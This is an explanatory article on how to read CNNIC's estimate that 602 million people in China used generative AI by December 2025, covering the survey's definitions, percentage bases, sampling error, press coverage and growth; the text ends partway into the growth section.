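# China's 602 million generative AI users: how to read and check the CNNIC figure

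## What CNNIC reported and who CNNIC is

The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC) estimates that 602 million people in China, or 42.8% of the population, were using generative artificial intelligence (AI) in December 2025. That is 353 million more than a year earlier, an increase of 141.7%. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound, video or code on request, and chatbots are its most familiar form. The estimate comes from the 57th edition of CNNIC's Statistical Report on China's Internet Development (*第 57 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告*, 2026).

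CNNIC has since put the total above 700 million for mid-2026, in a separate report on generative AI that People's Daily Online covered at the end of September in *中国の生成AIユーザーが7億人超に 最新報告* (2026). Anyone who quotes 602 million should therefore include its date, December 2025.

CNNIC estimated the 602 million figure from a telephone survey, not from counts of accounts or downloads. It defines a user as anyone who has used a generative AI product or service in the past six months, however rarely.

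Generative AI, with 602 million users, ranks somewhere in the middle of online activities in China. CNNIC puts the country's internet users at 1.125 billion. Of these, 1.094 billion use instant messaging, 782 million use search engines, 630 million order meals online, 573 million play online games and 539 million hail cars through an app. A year earlier, generative AI had about 249 million users, fewer than online education's 355 million. Over the following year it overtook online education, car-hailing and games.

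### Generative AI and the main Chinese products

Developers make a generative AI system by training a model on a very large body of existing text, images or sound. The model can then produce new material on request, such as a summary of a contract or a picture from a one-line description. CNNIC's definition, in a footnote, covers text, images, sound, video and code. It includes picture generators but not face recognition at a payment counter, which identifies a person without creating anything. CNNIC also warns in the footnote that people often confuse generative AI with large language models, which are the part of it that handles language.

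Four names come up often in writing about this market. Doubao is the chatbot of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin. DeepSeek is a Hangzhou company whose chatbot and models share its name, and anyone may download the models for free. Qwen is both Alibaba's family of models and the chatbot that runs on them. Yuanbao is the assistant of Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat.

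These four are a small part of the services available. A company must file a generative AI service with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), before offering it to the Chinese public. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed filing, 446 of them during that year. Companies had also registered 435 applications with the CAC's local offices; these use a model that someone else has already filed.

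This kind of borrowing also means people may use a model without knowing its name. CNNIC gives the example of Hangzhou's digital tourist guide, which runs on DeepSeek. A visitor who asks the guide for directions uses DeepSeek's model without opening DeepSeek's app.

Foreign products probably account for little of the total. China Daily (2025) reported that, in a survey CNNIC cited in October 2025, more than 90% of users had a domestic model as their first choice. Those users may also use foreign products, though, and CNNIC's definition of a user does not distinguish Chinese products from foreign ones.

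### What kind of body CNNIC is

CNNIC's main business is running part of the internet's infrastructure. It manages .cn, the ending of Chinese web addresses. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which keeps the global list of such endings, lists CNNIC as the manager in its *Delegation Record for .CN*. CNNIC also hands out blocks of internet addresses to Chinese network operators.

According to *Brand Culture*, a page on CNNIC's website, a computing centre of the Chinese Academy of Sciences set up CNNIC in June 1997 on the decision of a State Council office, and the first statistical report followed that November. In the foreword to its *第 52 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2023), CNNIC writes that the state authorities chose it in 1997 to lead the survey work, and that this led to its custom of publishing at the start and in the middle of each year.

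On its twentieth anniversary in 2017, CNNIC counted 39 reports and described its data as widely cited by the United Nations and the International Telecommunication Union. This is CNNIC's own account, and citation doesn't show that anyone checked the data. Still, few organisations have surveyed a country's internet use for so long. That experience applies only partly to the generative AI figure, because the series in the 57th report begins in December 2024 and has only three data points.

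CNNIC's supervising body has changed, so older descriptions can mislead. CNNIC is now a public institution affiliated with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), but in 2012 it still belonged to the Academy of Sciences. That year it applied to ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names worldwide, to run a new Chinese-language domain. ICANN's *New gTLD Application* (2012) gives the applicant's legal name as that of the Academy's computer network centre, followed by CNNIC in brackets.

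The ministry's predecessor authorised CNNIC as the Chinese registry in 2000, well before CNNIC left the Academy. China Daily's *Internet domain name registration* (2019) describes the same arrangement, in which the ministry (MIIT) is in charge of domain names and CNNIC operates them under the ministry's authority. The CAC, a separate body, handles the filings. CNNIC takes the filing counts from the CAC and lists it among the organisations that supported the 57th report.

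CNNIC's supervision matters somewhat for the number. MIIT's job includes promoting the AI industry, and the State Council has a national programme, "AI Plus", to spread AI through the economy. In the foreword to the 57th report, CNNIC presents the past five years as a brilliant set of results for the national plan. A high adoption figure is welcome to the people CNNIC answers to, so readers are right to want to see the method.

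However, CNNIC also publishes numbers that the ministry probably did not want. In 2025, online shopping users fell from 974 million to 937 million, and search engine users fell from 878 million to 782 million. Online education also lost users. CNNIC would be unlikely to publish these declines if it only reported what pleased its superiors.

CNNIC does choose what to put at the front of its report, which opens with about a page of key figures. For almost every online service listed there, it gives the change from the previous year. The exception is online shopping, where it gives only the 937 million, and the fall appears only in a later table. For the generative AI figure too, CNNIC's tables and footnotes deserve more trust than its summary, and much more than a news story written from the summary.

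### The release and what the press made of it

CNNIC released the report on 5 February 2026. The full Chinese text is on its website at an address dated 4 March, and English-language outlets ran the story again that week. A search therefore turns up seemingly new reports of 602 million users a month apart, but they are all based on the same survey, with data up to December 2025.

Xinhua, the state news agency, published the fullest report that day. Its *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026) gave the total, the growth and the 42.8% figure. *Number of Generative AI Users in China Hits 602 Mln* (2026), a few lines published the same day by the technology news site TMTPost, included neither the growth nor the percentage. A day later, Cao's *Students, SMEs fuel surge in AI usage* (2026), in China Daily, added how many people use the software for different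 purposes but left out the 42.8% figure.

In March, the news service ECNS published *China's generative AI users hit 602 million in 2025* (Zhang, 2026), and People's Daily Online published *China's generative AI users top 600 mln* (2026). Zhang attributes the number to an official report "cited by state media", so the ECNS story is second-hand.

| Story | Date (2026) | Growth in the year | 42.8% | Who counts as a user |
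|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xinhua | 5 February | 141.7% | yes | no |
| TMTPost | 5 February | no | no | no |
| Cao | 6 February | "nearly 142 percent" | no | no |
| Zhang | 3 March | 141.7% | yes | no |
| People's Daily Online | 4 March | 141.7% | yes | no |

The last column matters most. None of the five stories says that using generative AI once in six months is enough to count as a user. CNNIC states this in a footnote to the 42.8%, which is easy to miss. The stories also don't mention that the number comes from a telephone survey. The three that report the 42.8% call it a "penetration rate" or a "nationwide adoption rate" without explaining that it is a share of the whole population, including children and people without internet access.

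Xinhua and People's Daily Online left out CNNIC's definition of a user, although they had space for it. Xinhua reported that a factory's defect rate had dropped from three per thousand to five per ten thousand, and it covered the sales of Chinese micro-dramas abroad. People's Daily Online had a paragraph on the Communist Party's leadership in AI and another on patents. A reader who knew only these stories could reasonably conclude that 602 million people in China use a chatbot habitually, which CNNIC's definition does not support.

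Press coverage is almost the only source for readers who don't know Chinese. In April 2026, CNNIC's English front page still listed the 54th report, three editions behind the latest, among its news. The Chinese report is still worth opening, with a translation tool if needed. The user figures are in the chapter on generative AI, and the definitions are in the footnotes on that chapter's first page. The first appendix explains the survey.

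Official bodies, as well as newspapers, also repeat figures from this series without their dates. In June 2026 the National Data Administration published its yearly report on "Digital China". *《数字中国发展报告（2025年）》全文发布* (高, 2026), a summary of the report for Xinhua, puts the number of people using AI to answer questions at 457 million at the end of 2025. The same paragraph then gives the share of generative AI users under 40 as 74.6%, with no date.

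The first number is from December 2025. The second is from June of that year, when CNNIC counted 515 million users, according to Newsgd's *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln*. By December, the share of users under 40 had fallen to 69.7%, based on the age bands in the 57th report. The five-point difference is small, but the older figure hides the change CNNIC pointed out in February, that middle-aged and older people had begun using the software.

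### What to ask of a figure like this

Most of these mistakes happen when people repeat a number without the details needed to interpret it. Readers can recover those details by asking four questions, which work equally well for company announcements, foreign surveys and CNNIC's 602 million figure.

The first thing to check is who was counted. A figure may refer to people, accounts or devices, and one person can easily have several accounts or devices. It may cover everybody or only adults, and a "user" may be somebody who used the service once or somebody who uses it every day.

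CNNIC gets its figure by phoning people and asking them about their use. An analytics firm records which apps people open on their phones, and a company uses data from its own servers and decides what to announce. Each method misses something. People forget or misremember what they have used, and a log of one app doesn't show use of the assistant inside another.

The figures are one to four months old when they make headlines. CNNIC published the count for December 2025 in early February 2026, but the count for June 2025 only in October. A growth rate also depends on its starting date, which for the 141.7% is December 2024.

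Finally, comparing percentages between countries requires knowing what group each is based on. The 602 million users are 42.8% of China's population but a considerably larger share of its internet users. Another country's percentage may be a share of either group, or of working-age adults.

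## Who counts as a user, and a percentage of whom

The 57th report gives its six-month definition of a generative AI user in one line, in footnote 64. The verb form there, 使用过, means "have used" at some point, so a single use is enough. The glossary at the back of the report defines internet users, mobile internet users and rural internet users, but not generative AI users.

### One use in six months

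The 602 million users include a person who asked a phone's AI assistant one question in August 2025 and never used it again, as well as a programmer who uses a coding tool all day. Each counts as one user, whether they pay for a subscription or use a free version.

CNNIC once defined internet users more strictly. In January 2006 it counted only people who spent at least an hour a week online, according to *Internet use in China tops 110 million* (2006), a news story from that month. It found 111 million users, 8.5% of the population.

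The 2006 test of an hour a week would be demanding for generative AI. The analytics firm QuestMobile, whose figures CNNIC prints, put the average time in AI companies' own apps at 143.2 minutes a month in December 2025, a little over half an hour a week. For the assistants that phone makers install, the average was 5.7 minutes a month. These averages suggest that a good many of the 602 million would fail the test, but we can't calculate how many from them, since heavy users may account for much of the time.

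The six-month limit also excludes past users. A person who tried DeepSeek in February 2025 and then stopped using generative AI counted in June but not in December. So more than 602 million people in China have probably used generative AI at some time. It is also slightly wrong to say that 602 million people used it in 2025, because the December count covers only about the second half of the year.

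### Three possible bases

The 57th report gives all the numbers needed to work out the percentages. Mainland China has 1.125 billion internet users and 279 million non-users, for a total of about 1.404 billion people. Of the non-users, 216 million are aged six or over. The other 63 million are children under six, whom CNNIC neither interviews nor counts as internet users, even if they go online.

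| Base | People | 602 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 1,404 million | 42.8% |
| People aged six and over | 1,341 million | 44.9% |
| Internet users | 1,125 million | 53.5% |

(Dividing the rounded figures in the first row gives 42.9%. CNNIC presumably worked from unrounded ones.)

The 53.5% is correct only if everyone who uses generative AI is also an internet user, which is nearly true. CNNIC mentions that smart tourist guides and digital ordering reach some people who are not online, but they are very unlikely to be numerous enough to change the percentage.

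In its key figures, CNNIC gives generative AI use as a share of the population but use of every other online service as a share of internet users, which makes the percentages easy to misread. Generative AI has 29 million more users than online games, yet it is listed at 42.8% and games at 50.9%. As a share of internet users, generative AI is at 53.5%, between games and meal ordering (56.0%).

Applying either percentage to the wrong group makes the claim false. "42.8% of China's internet users use generative AI" would mean 482 million people, which is 120 million too few. "53.5% of Chinese people use generative AI" would mean 751 million, which is 149 million too many. "42.8% of Chinese adults" is also wrong, but readers can't calculate the correct share from CNNIC's published figures, because the total includes children from the age of six and the report's youngest age band runs up to 19.

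The technology news site TechNode (2025) made the first of these mistakes in October 2025, when it reported CNNIC's June count of 515 million users and added that the technology reached 36.5% of the country's internet users. China had 1.123 billion internet users at that time, so the right share was 45.9%. Readers can catch this mistake by dividing the number of users by the percentage. Here, 515 million divided by 0.365 is 1.41 billion, which is the population of China.

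The same check works on the newer figure of more than 700 million users. *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人*, a Xinhua story (王, 2026), gives a penetration rate above 50%. Half of 1.4 billion is 700 million, so the base is again the whole population. Comparing that rate with the 53.5% of internet users for December 2025 could wrongly suggest that growth had stopped. A total of 700 million would be about 62% of that month's internet users.

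The base of a percentage can also change within a few paragraphs. In the generative AI pages of CNNIC's *第 55 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告*, which has data for December 2024, 17.7% is a share of the population, 41.5% is a share of internet users in their twenties, and 77.6% is a share of people who already use generative AI.

### Which products people used

CNNIC also asked users what kinds of product they had used. The answers are percentages of the 602 million users, so multiplying each one by 602 million gives the number of people.

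| Type of product | Share of users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Apps | 86.0% | 518 million |
| Assistants built into phones and other mobile devices | 41.4% | 249 million |
| Websites | 33.7% | 203 million |
| Desktop programs | 24.7% | 149 million |
| Plug-ins inside other mobile apps | 22.8% | 137 million |

People could name more than one type. The shares add up to 208.6%, so the average user had used about two.

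This table gives an upper limit on how much phone assistants could inflate the total. Only 14% of users, about 84 million people, had not used a generative AI app. They include everyone who qualifies solely through a phone's assistant, along with people who used only a website, a desktop program or a plug-in. Excluding all of them would leave 518 million users, or 36.9% of the population, so the wide range of products accounts for at most six points of the 42.8%. Counting people who used a product only once could easily matter more, because that threshold applies to the apps too.

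The calculation assumes that people categorize their software correctly, which is hard to do in a telephone survey. People may well see the assistant on their phone as just another app. Older assistants could also set an alarm or call a relative without generating anything, and people who used them for that may still have said they used generative AI. QuestMobile has an easier task because it can sort software by name. TechNode (2026) reported that QuestMobile measures native AI apps, which are built around a generative AI assistant, separately from plug-ins and AI installed by device makers.

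### AI inside search and chat

Much generative AI now reaches people who didn't look for it. According to CNNIC's *第 56 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2025), AI-generated content on the mobile search result pages of Baidu, a large Chinese search company, rose from 22% to 35% between January and April 2025. Baidu has since redesigned its results page around AI summaries. In September 2025, WeChat introduced automatic replies for its public accounts, which companies and writers use to publish. The AI learns from an account's old articles and answers readers' private messages.

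On a literal reading of the footnote, anyone who reads an AI-generated search summary or receives an AI-generated reply from a company has used a generative AI service. But CNNIC learns only what people tell an interviewer, and people can't report what they didn't notice. Those who did notice may still think of it as searching or writing to a company.

Many people seem to leave these encounters out. Among CNNIC's five product types, a plug-in inside another app comes closest to an AI summary in a search app, and 137 million people said they had used such a plug-in. Nobody outside the search companies knows how many of China's 782 million search engine users saw an AI summary in the second half of 2025, but with AI content already at 35% in April, it was probably far more than 137 million. The 602 million figure is therefore probably too low as a count of people who came across generative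 AI output, although it is still too high as a count of those who regularly choose to use a chatbot.

There is a little direct evidence on awareness. CNNIC reported that in December 2024, 331 million people, or 23.5% of the population, had heard of generative AI products, and 249 million were users. So about three in four of those who had heard of the products had also used them. That is surprisingly high, because people usually hear of a new technology well before they try it.

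The phrase may be part of the reason. "Generative artificial intelligence product" is as much a technical term in Chinese as in English, and perhaps few people recognised it unless they had used one. CNNIC may also have asked about use only when people said they had heard of the products. In that case, someone who chatted with Doubao every evening but didn't know the term would never have been asked about use.

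By June 2025 CNNIC counted 515 million users, 184 million more than the number who had heard of such products six months earlier. DeepSeek had become famous in the meantime. Most of the additional users had probably just started. Others may already have been using generative AI and only then learned what it was called. The survey can't distinguish the two groups.

### The wording of the question

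The method appendices of CNNIC's 55th, 56th and 57th reports describe the telephone sampling and weighting but don't include the questionnaire. An outsider can't tell from them whether the interviewer says "generative AI", explains the term or reads out product names, which makes it harder to judge who counts as a user.

The wording of the survey question could change the result a good deal. A list of products such as Doubao and DeepSeek would remind people of ones they had tried and forgotten. Using only the technical term "generative AI" would miss some real users. Asking just about "AI" would probably count people who were thinking of smart speakers or face recognition.

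CNNIC did ask about particular products in the first half of 2025, and found Doubao and DeepSeek well ahead of the rest. But it describes this as a further inquiry among users of generative AI, so the product names may have come up only after the interviewer had sorted people into users and non-users.

CNNIC also uses its terms loosely. In the 55th report it counts users of generative AI "products", and in the 57th users of "products or services". In another chapter of the 57th, it writes that 30.9 million internet users aged 60 and over had used "artificial intelligence", without the word "generative". Yet that number agrees with the 5.1% of generative AI users in that age group, and the chapter's figure of 370 million AI users without a college education agrees with the breakdown of the 602 million. CNNIC evidently uses the two terms interchangeably in print. It is unknown whether its telephone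 interviewers do the same, but if they do, some of the 602 million were answering a broader question than the footnote implies.

### A lesson from internet use: 80.1% and 91.8%

The 57th report shows how much a percentage can depend on a definition. The main text says 80.1% of China's population uses the internet, while an appendix table gives 91.8% for the same month. The second figure is for "individuals using the internet", an indicator of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Applied to the whole population, the 11.7-point gap is about 164 million people.

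| Date | CNNIC's main rate | ITU indicator |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 78.0% | 91.5% |
| December 2024 | 78.6% | 92.0% |
| June 2025 | 79.7% | 91.6% |
| December 2025 | 80.1% | 91.8% |

In a note to the table, CNNIC says it calculated the higher figure from the share of individuals in China who use the internet, taking into account how other countries usually report the indicator. It gives no formula, so readers have to infer the rest of the method.

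The recall period can't explain why the ITU's figure is higher than CNNIC's, because the ITU's period is shorter, which can only lower its count. IndexMundi's *China*, which republishes ITU data, gives the ITU's definition of an internet user as anyone who has been online in the last three months. CNNIC's definition allows six months.

An age limit is a more plausible explanation for the gap. Excluding the 63 million children under six raises CNNIC's rate from 80.1% to 83.9%, which closes about a third of the gap. An upper age limit would raise the rate more, because people aged 60 and over make up 53.6% of those who are offline. CNNIC doesn't make clear whether that is 53.6% of all 279 million people offline or only of the 216 million aged six and over. Either way, between 90% and 94% of people aged 6 to 59 are online. An age limit could therefore produce a figure close to 91.8%, but CNNIC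 doesn't mention one, so this is a guess.

The method behind the appendix table has also changed. CNNIC's figure for household internet access fell from 100% in December 2024 to 90.4% a year later. That drop can't reflect households going offline, because the country gained 17 million internet users over the same year. For mobile phone ownership, CNNIC says it switched in 2025 from a calculation based on operators' data to its own survey. The ITU indicator fell from 92.0% to 91.6% in the first half of 2025 while CNNIC's main rate rose. A change in the calculation is a likelier cause than people giving up the internet.

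*China's Internet Penetration* (2026), a page on a small data website, repeats the higher figure, 92.0% for 2024, and traces it to World Bank and ITU data. IndexMundi gives 70.4% for 2020, which matches CNNIC's rate at the start of the five-year plan that began in 2021, so the two series seem to have agreed then and diverged later. A chart that joined 70.4% to 92.0% would show a rise of 21.6 points in four years, while CNNIC's main series rose by 8.2 points.

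The choice between the two also affects the percentage of internet users who use generative AI. If 91.8% of the population were online, China would have about 1.289 billion internet users, and the 602 million would be 46.7% of them. With CNNIC's own count, the share is 53.5%.

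## How the survey produces the number and how far to trust it

CNNIC phones a sample of people across mainland China and scales their answers up to the whole population. Its stated margin of error works out to about 9 million people either way, which puts the total between 593 and 611 million. That margin covers only the effect of chance on who was sampled. Other errors could move the total by several tens of millions, so "about 600 million" is safer than "602 million" unless an exact quotation is needed.

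### From phone numbers to a national total

According to the first appendix of the 57th report, CNNIC tries to reach residents aged six or over who have a mobile phone or a home landline. Student dormitory phones count as home landlines, but office phones don't. The survey excludes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan.

CNNIC draws its sample from two lists, one of landlines and one of mobile numbers. Many people with a landline also have a mobile, so they have two chances of being called. Statisticians usually correct for this by giving these people's answers less weight, but CNNIC doesn't say whether it does this. It also doesn't mention people with two mobile numbers, who have an extra chance of being called too and may well be keener users of technology than average.

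CNNIC samples each of the 31 provinces, municipalities and autonomous regions separately, so chance can't leave out Tibet or over-represent Guangdong. Within each province, it divides the mobile interviews among cities by population, and the landline interviews by the number of people in each city who have a landline.

CNNIC then generates phone numbers for each city by adding four random digits to all the mobile exchange codes, the opening digits that tie a number to a place. It dials the numbers in random order. It generates landline numbers in much the same way. Many of these numbers will be out of service, but an unlisted number is as likely to come up as a listed one. A worker who kept a Henan number after moving to Shenzhen presumably ends up in Henan's sample, which should matter little for a national total.

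The interviews are computer-assisted: the interviewer reads the questions from a screen and enters the answers directly.

The people who answer never exactly match the country's population, so CNNIC weights the results. Suppose that people over 60 are 20% of a province but only 10% of those interviewed there. Each of their answers then counts twice, and everyone else's counts slightly less than once. CNNIC takes the population figures from the provincial statistics offices and adjusts for several characteristics at once, though it doesn't list them. Finally, it multiplies the weighted share of users by the population.

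CNNIC says it uses this weighting to estimate the number of internet users. It cites the same survey as the source for its generative AI charts, so it presumably used the same procedure to calculate the 602 million figure.

### What the 0.64 points mean

CNNIC gives a maximum error of 0.64 percentage points at 95% confidence for any proportion in the survey. If CNNIC repeated the survey many times with new random samples, about 95 in 100 results would fall within 0.64 points of what it would have got by interviewing everybody in the same way. For generative AI, the range is 42.2% to 43.4% of the population. The margin on the total is 9 million people either way, which is 0.64% of 1.404 billion.

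The stated error is a "maximum" because sampling error is largest when a population splits evenly. The margin at 42.8% is almost as wide as at 50%, so the stated figure is a good approximation for the generative AI estimate.

The margin also gives an idea of how many people CNNIC interviewed. In a simple random sample, where everyone has the same chance of selection and every answer counts equally, the formula is:

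margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the proportion, n is the number of interviews, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. Setting p at 0.5 and the margin at 0.0064 gives n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.0064², or about 23,400 interviews. The formula doesn't include population size, so a sample of 23,400 is about as precise for China as for Belgium.

Percentages within a smaller group have wider margins of error. If CNNIC interviewed 23,400 people, about 10,500 would have been generative AI users, and percentages based on those users would have a margin of up to one percentage point. A one-point difference between two groups of users is too small to show that the groups really differ.

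### The missing sample size

The method appendix of the 57th report has a heading for sample size, but under it CNNIC writes only that the sample covers 31 provinces. CNNIC used to publish the number. Its *中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2015) reports a sample of 76,000 people, half reached by landline and half by mobile. Another edition from those years gives 60,000, again split evenly.

More recent editions give a margin of error but no sample size, as CNNIC's *第 53 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* does for December 2023. The last column of the table gives the missing figure, calculated with the formula for a simple random sample.

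| Data from | Stated sample | Stated margin | Implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | 76,000 | none | margin of 0.36 points |
| December 2023 | none | 0.48 points | 41,700 interviews |
| December 2024 | none | 0.66 points | 22,000 interviews |
| December 2025 | none | 0.64 points | 23,400 interviews |

If CNNIC calculated the margin the same way each time, it cut the sample by almost half during 2024. The first generative AI figure in this series, 249 million, came from that smaller sample.

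The interview numbers in the table are minimums for a survey like CNNIC's, because weighting makes a sample less precise. If a population is half young and half old but the sample is two-thirds young, each older person's answer must count twice as much as a younger person's, so the result depends heavily on a small group. CNNIC would then need about 26,400 interviews to match the precision of 23,400 equally weighted ones. The loss of precision is usually larger when a survey adjusts for several characteristics.

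CNNIC doesn't make clear whether its 0.64-point margin of error allows for this. If it does, CNNIC interviewed more than 23,400 people. If CNNIC used the textbook formula, it interviewed about 23,400 and the true margin is somewhat wider than 0.64 points.

A footnote to the chapter on small businesses gives one clue to the sample size. It says the survey included more than 10,000 company employees, 5,687 of them at small and medium-sized firms. In a sample of 23,400, company employees would make up at least 43%. That is a high share for a survey that also includes schoolchildren, pensioners and farmers, so the sample was probably larger. But the share may also be high because people of working age are easier to reach by mobile, or because CNNIC interviewed extra employees for that chapter.

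### An outside comparison

In *Surveying Internet Users in China*, Stockmann and Luo (2025) compared CNNIC's figures with their own 2018 China Internet Survey. They believe it was the first nationally representative survey designed mainly to study internet use in China. The two sources led to very different conclusions about the share of people online, the gaps between regions and between urban and rural areas, and the popularity of different social media platforms.

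The team drew 75 townships at random, chose small squares of land within them using population maps, and sent interviewers to the households nearest the centre of each square. This method reaches migrants, whom lists of registered residents leave out, and it doesn't depend on people having phones. Of 4,686 eligible households, 67.1% took part, which gave 3,144 respondents aged 18 to 65.

Stockmann and Luo conclude that CNNIC's sampling leads it to underestimate the number of adults online. But their main complaint is that CNNIC doesn't disclose enough for outsiders to tell how it arrives at its final estimates. It gives no response rate, no sample size for each province and no account of how it handles the overlap between landlines and mobiles.

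Their survey had 3,144 respondents, so its margin of sampling error is at least 1.7 percentage points, and probably much larger because the respondents live in only 75 townships. Some of its disagreement with CNNIC must also come from age, since CNNIC includes children and people over 65. The fieldwork was done four years before ChatGPT's release, so the survey can't test the 602 million figure directly. It is still good evidence of how much the choice of method can matter, and it helps in assessing some of the errors below.

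### Errors that the margin leaves out

The most worrying error comes from people who don't pick up or who refuse to take part. CNNIC sets a target number of completed interviews for each city and generates phone numbers to meet it, so it can fill its sample however many people hang up. In the 2015 report, CNNIC required interviewers in its separate survey of companies to try an unreachable number at least three times, but it gave no such rule for the survey of individuals.

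People who refuse the survey or can't be reached could bias the count either way. People are more willing to answer surveys on subjects that interest them, and those happy to discuss the internet with a stranger are probably more likely than others to have tried a chatbot, which would make the count too high. Busy young office workers may be hard to reach, which would make it too low. Weighting by age would correct much of the second bias, but it can't correct for differences in enthusiasm among people of the same age.

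If generative AI users were 10% more likely than non-users to complete the interview, the true number would be about 571 million, 31 million below the published figure and far outside the stated margin.

Some people also give the answer they think sounds good. The government promotes AI heavily, so "yes" may seem the better reply to a caller from a national internet body, which would inflate the count. A few people have reasons to say no, such as a student who isn't supposed to use a chatbot for homework, or someone who gets around China's internet controls to use a blocked foreign product. Stockmann and Luo were concerned that people would be reluctant to admit getting around the controls, so instead of asking directly, they showed them a list of websites, some of them blocked, and asked which ones they had visited. But most people have no reason to hide that they use Doubao, so the pressure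 to please is probably stronger than the reluctance to admit use.

Memory errors can also raise or lower the count. People forget a single question they asked a chatbot five months ago, which lowers it. They also remember things as more recent than they were, so someone who last used DeepSeek eight months ago may report using it within the past six.

Self-reports of general internet use are quite reliable. The China Internet Survey asked respondents whether they went online and also whether they did specific things, such as shopping online or using WeChat. Only 25 of the 3,144 respondents were internet users by their other answers but hadn't described themselves that way. Generative AI use is easier to overlook. People who forget their use or don't notice it probably outnumber those who misdate it, so these errors likely produce an undercount overall.

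CNNIC assumes it can ignore internet users who have no phone, because a study from late 2005 found very few of them and phones have spread since. The same justification appears in the 2015 report and in the latest one. Using their 2018 data, Stockmann and Luo estimated that this group made up about 4% of internet users, including people who went online in internet cafés. If the survey still missed 4% of generative AI users for this reason, the true total would be about 627 million.

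The group is probably smaller now. CNNIC puts mobile phone ownership at 98.8%, but it takes this figure from the same telephone survey, which is likely to miss people without phones. The figure also can't be a share of the whole population, because the remaining 1.2% would be only 17 million people, and China has 63 million children under six. The figure for a year earlier, 99.1%, is better founded because CNNIC estimated it from the number of individual customers at China Unicom, one of the big operators, and the operators' market shares. Both figures suggest this error is minor for adults.

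The survey is weakest for children. CNNIC counts about 47 million internet users aged six to ten. Few children that young have their own phone number, so interviewers must reach many of them through a parent's phone or the family landline. CNNIC doesn't explain whether the child or the parent then answers, or how the interviewer chooses between members of a household. A parent may not know what a child does on a tablet, which would lower the count, or may assume that any talking toy uses generative AI, which would raise it.

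The direction of any error is therefore unclear, but an error could change the national total substantially, because people aged 19 or under make up 26.4% of the users, or about 159 million. If the estimate for this group were wrong by a fifth, the total would be off by about 32 million.

### Swings in CNNIC's other figures

CNNIC's figures for older online services give a rough idea of the combined size of these errors. Most people in China already shop online, and habits like that change slowly, so the figures should be fairly smooth over time. But several of them jumped in December 2024 and fell back a year later.

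| Share of internet users | December 2023 | December 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online payment | 87.3% | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| Online shopping | 83.8% | 87.9% | 83.2% |
| Search engines | 75.7% | 79.2% | 69.5% |
| Online literature | 47.6% | 51.9% | 46.7% |
| Travel booking | 46.6% | 49.5% | 45.8% |

Chance can explain a change of about one point between two surveys of this size, but most of these changes are three to five points. The fall in search engine use may be real, since chatbots now answer many questions that people used to type into Baidu. It is harder to explain why tens of millions of people would take up online novels one year and drop them the next. It is also odd, though possible, that the number of online shoppers fell in 2025 while online retail sales grew by 8.6%, a statistics bureau figure that CNNIC prints in the same chapter.

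More likely, the survey itself changed. In December 2024 CNNIC may have reached people who were slightly more active online than usual, or worded some questions differently. The wider margin of error that year also suggests a change in the sample.

Three to five percentage points of China's internet users is 34 to 56 million people. If the generative AI figure is off by that much, the true number of users by CNNIC's own definition would be between about 550 and 650 million. This margin is a rough judgement, not a calculated one, but it is more realistic than 9 million.

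How people understand the survey's questions also affects comparisons with other services. Generative AI's lead of 29 million users over online games is larger than chance would explain, but small enough that differences in how people understood the two questions could account for it. Its lead of 275 million over online education is too large to be explained that way.

### CNNIC's official position

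Stockmann and Luo point to research showing that local officials in China overstate economic growth because their promotion depends on it. This is one reason to distrust official Chinese statistics, but it doesn't fit CNNIC's survey very well. CNNIC gets its answers from individuals by phone, not from local officials. Any deliberate inflation would have to happen at CNNIC itself, in the wording of the questions or in the weighting. Nothing in the published figures shows that this happened, but CNNIC doesn't release the individual answers, so nobody outside can rule it out.

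CNNIC also has the advantages of long experience and support from the statistics bureau and the three main phone operators. Its 2015 and latest reports use the same definition of an internet user and the same basic method of dialling random numbers. Some of the changes are improvements. For its December 2014 data, CNNIC also ran an online questionnaire about popular services, open to anyone who clicked on a link. Such volunteers can't represent the country, and the current appendix no longer mentions a questionnaire of this kind.

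Outside researchers can't easily run a similar survey. Foreign-affiliated surveys in China need official approval and a partner from an approved list. Stockmann and Luo had to cut back their sensitive questions twice before they could go ahead. A data security law that took effect in 2021 has since made it harder to take survey data out of the country, and by 2022 nationally representative surveys with foreign partners had stopped.

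The best check on the 602 million figure would be a Chinese academic survey with face-to-face interviews, data open to researchers and a question about generative AI use over the same six months. The China Family Panel Studies at Peking University and the Chinese General Social Survey at Renmin University are the obvious candidates, because both are already nationwide interview surveys.

Commercial online surveys are a weaker check than they seem, because many researchers who use online panels set their age and sex quotas from CNNIC's reports. Their samples therefore already reflect CNNIC's description of Chinese internet users. News articles that repeat CNNIC's figures are an even weaker check. Stockmann and Luo counted 7,939 English-language news articles on China that cited CNNIC between 2000 and 2021, and found that such articles rarely discuss the problems with official statistics.

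## How to check the growth figure and what drove it

The 141.7% growth figure is arithmetically correct, but it combines two half-years with very different growth. The number of generative AI users in China rose by 266 million between December 2024 and June 2025, then by 87 million over the next six months. The release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 is the most likely trigger for the early jump, though CNNIC hasn't published any data on why people started using generative AI.

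### From 249 million to 602 million

CNNIC has given a total for five dates. The last two columns of the table come from subtracting and dividing the rounded totals.

| Date | Users | Share of population | Increase | Growth over six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 230 million | 16.4% | | |
| December 2024 | 249 million | 17.7% | 19 million | 8% |
| June 2025 | 515 million | 36.5% | 266 million | 107% |
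| December 2025 | 602 million | 42.8% | 87 million | 17% |
| June 2026 | over 700 million | over 50% | over 98 million | over 16% |

CNNIC charts only December 2024, June 2025 and December 2025 in its 57th report. The totals at either end of the table are harder to compare with those three.

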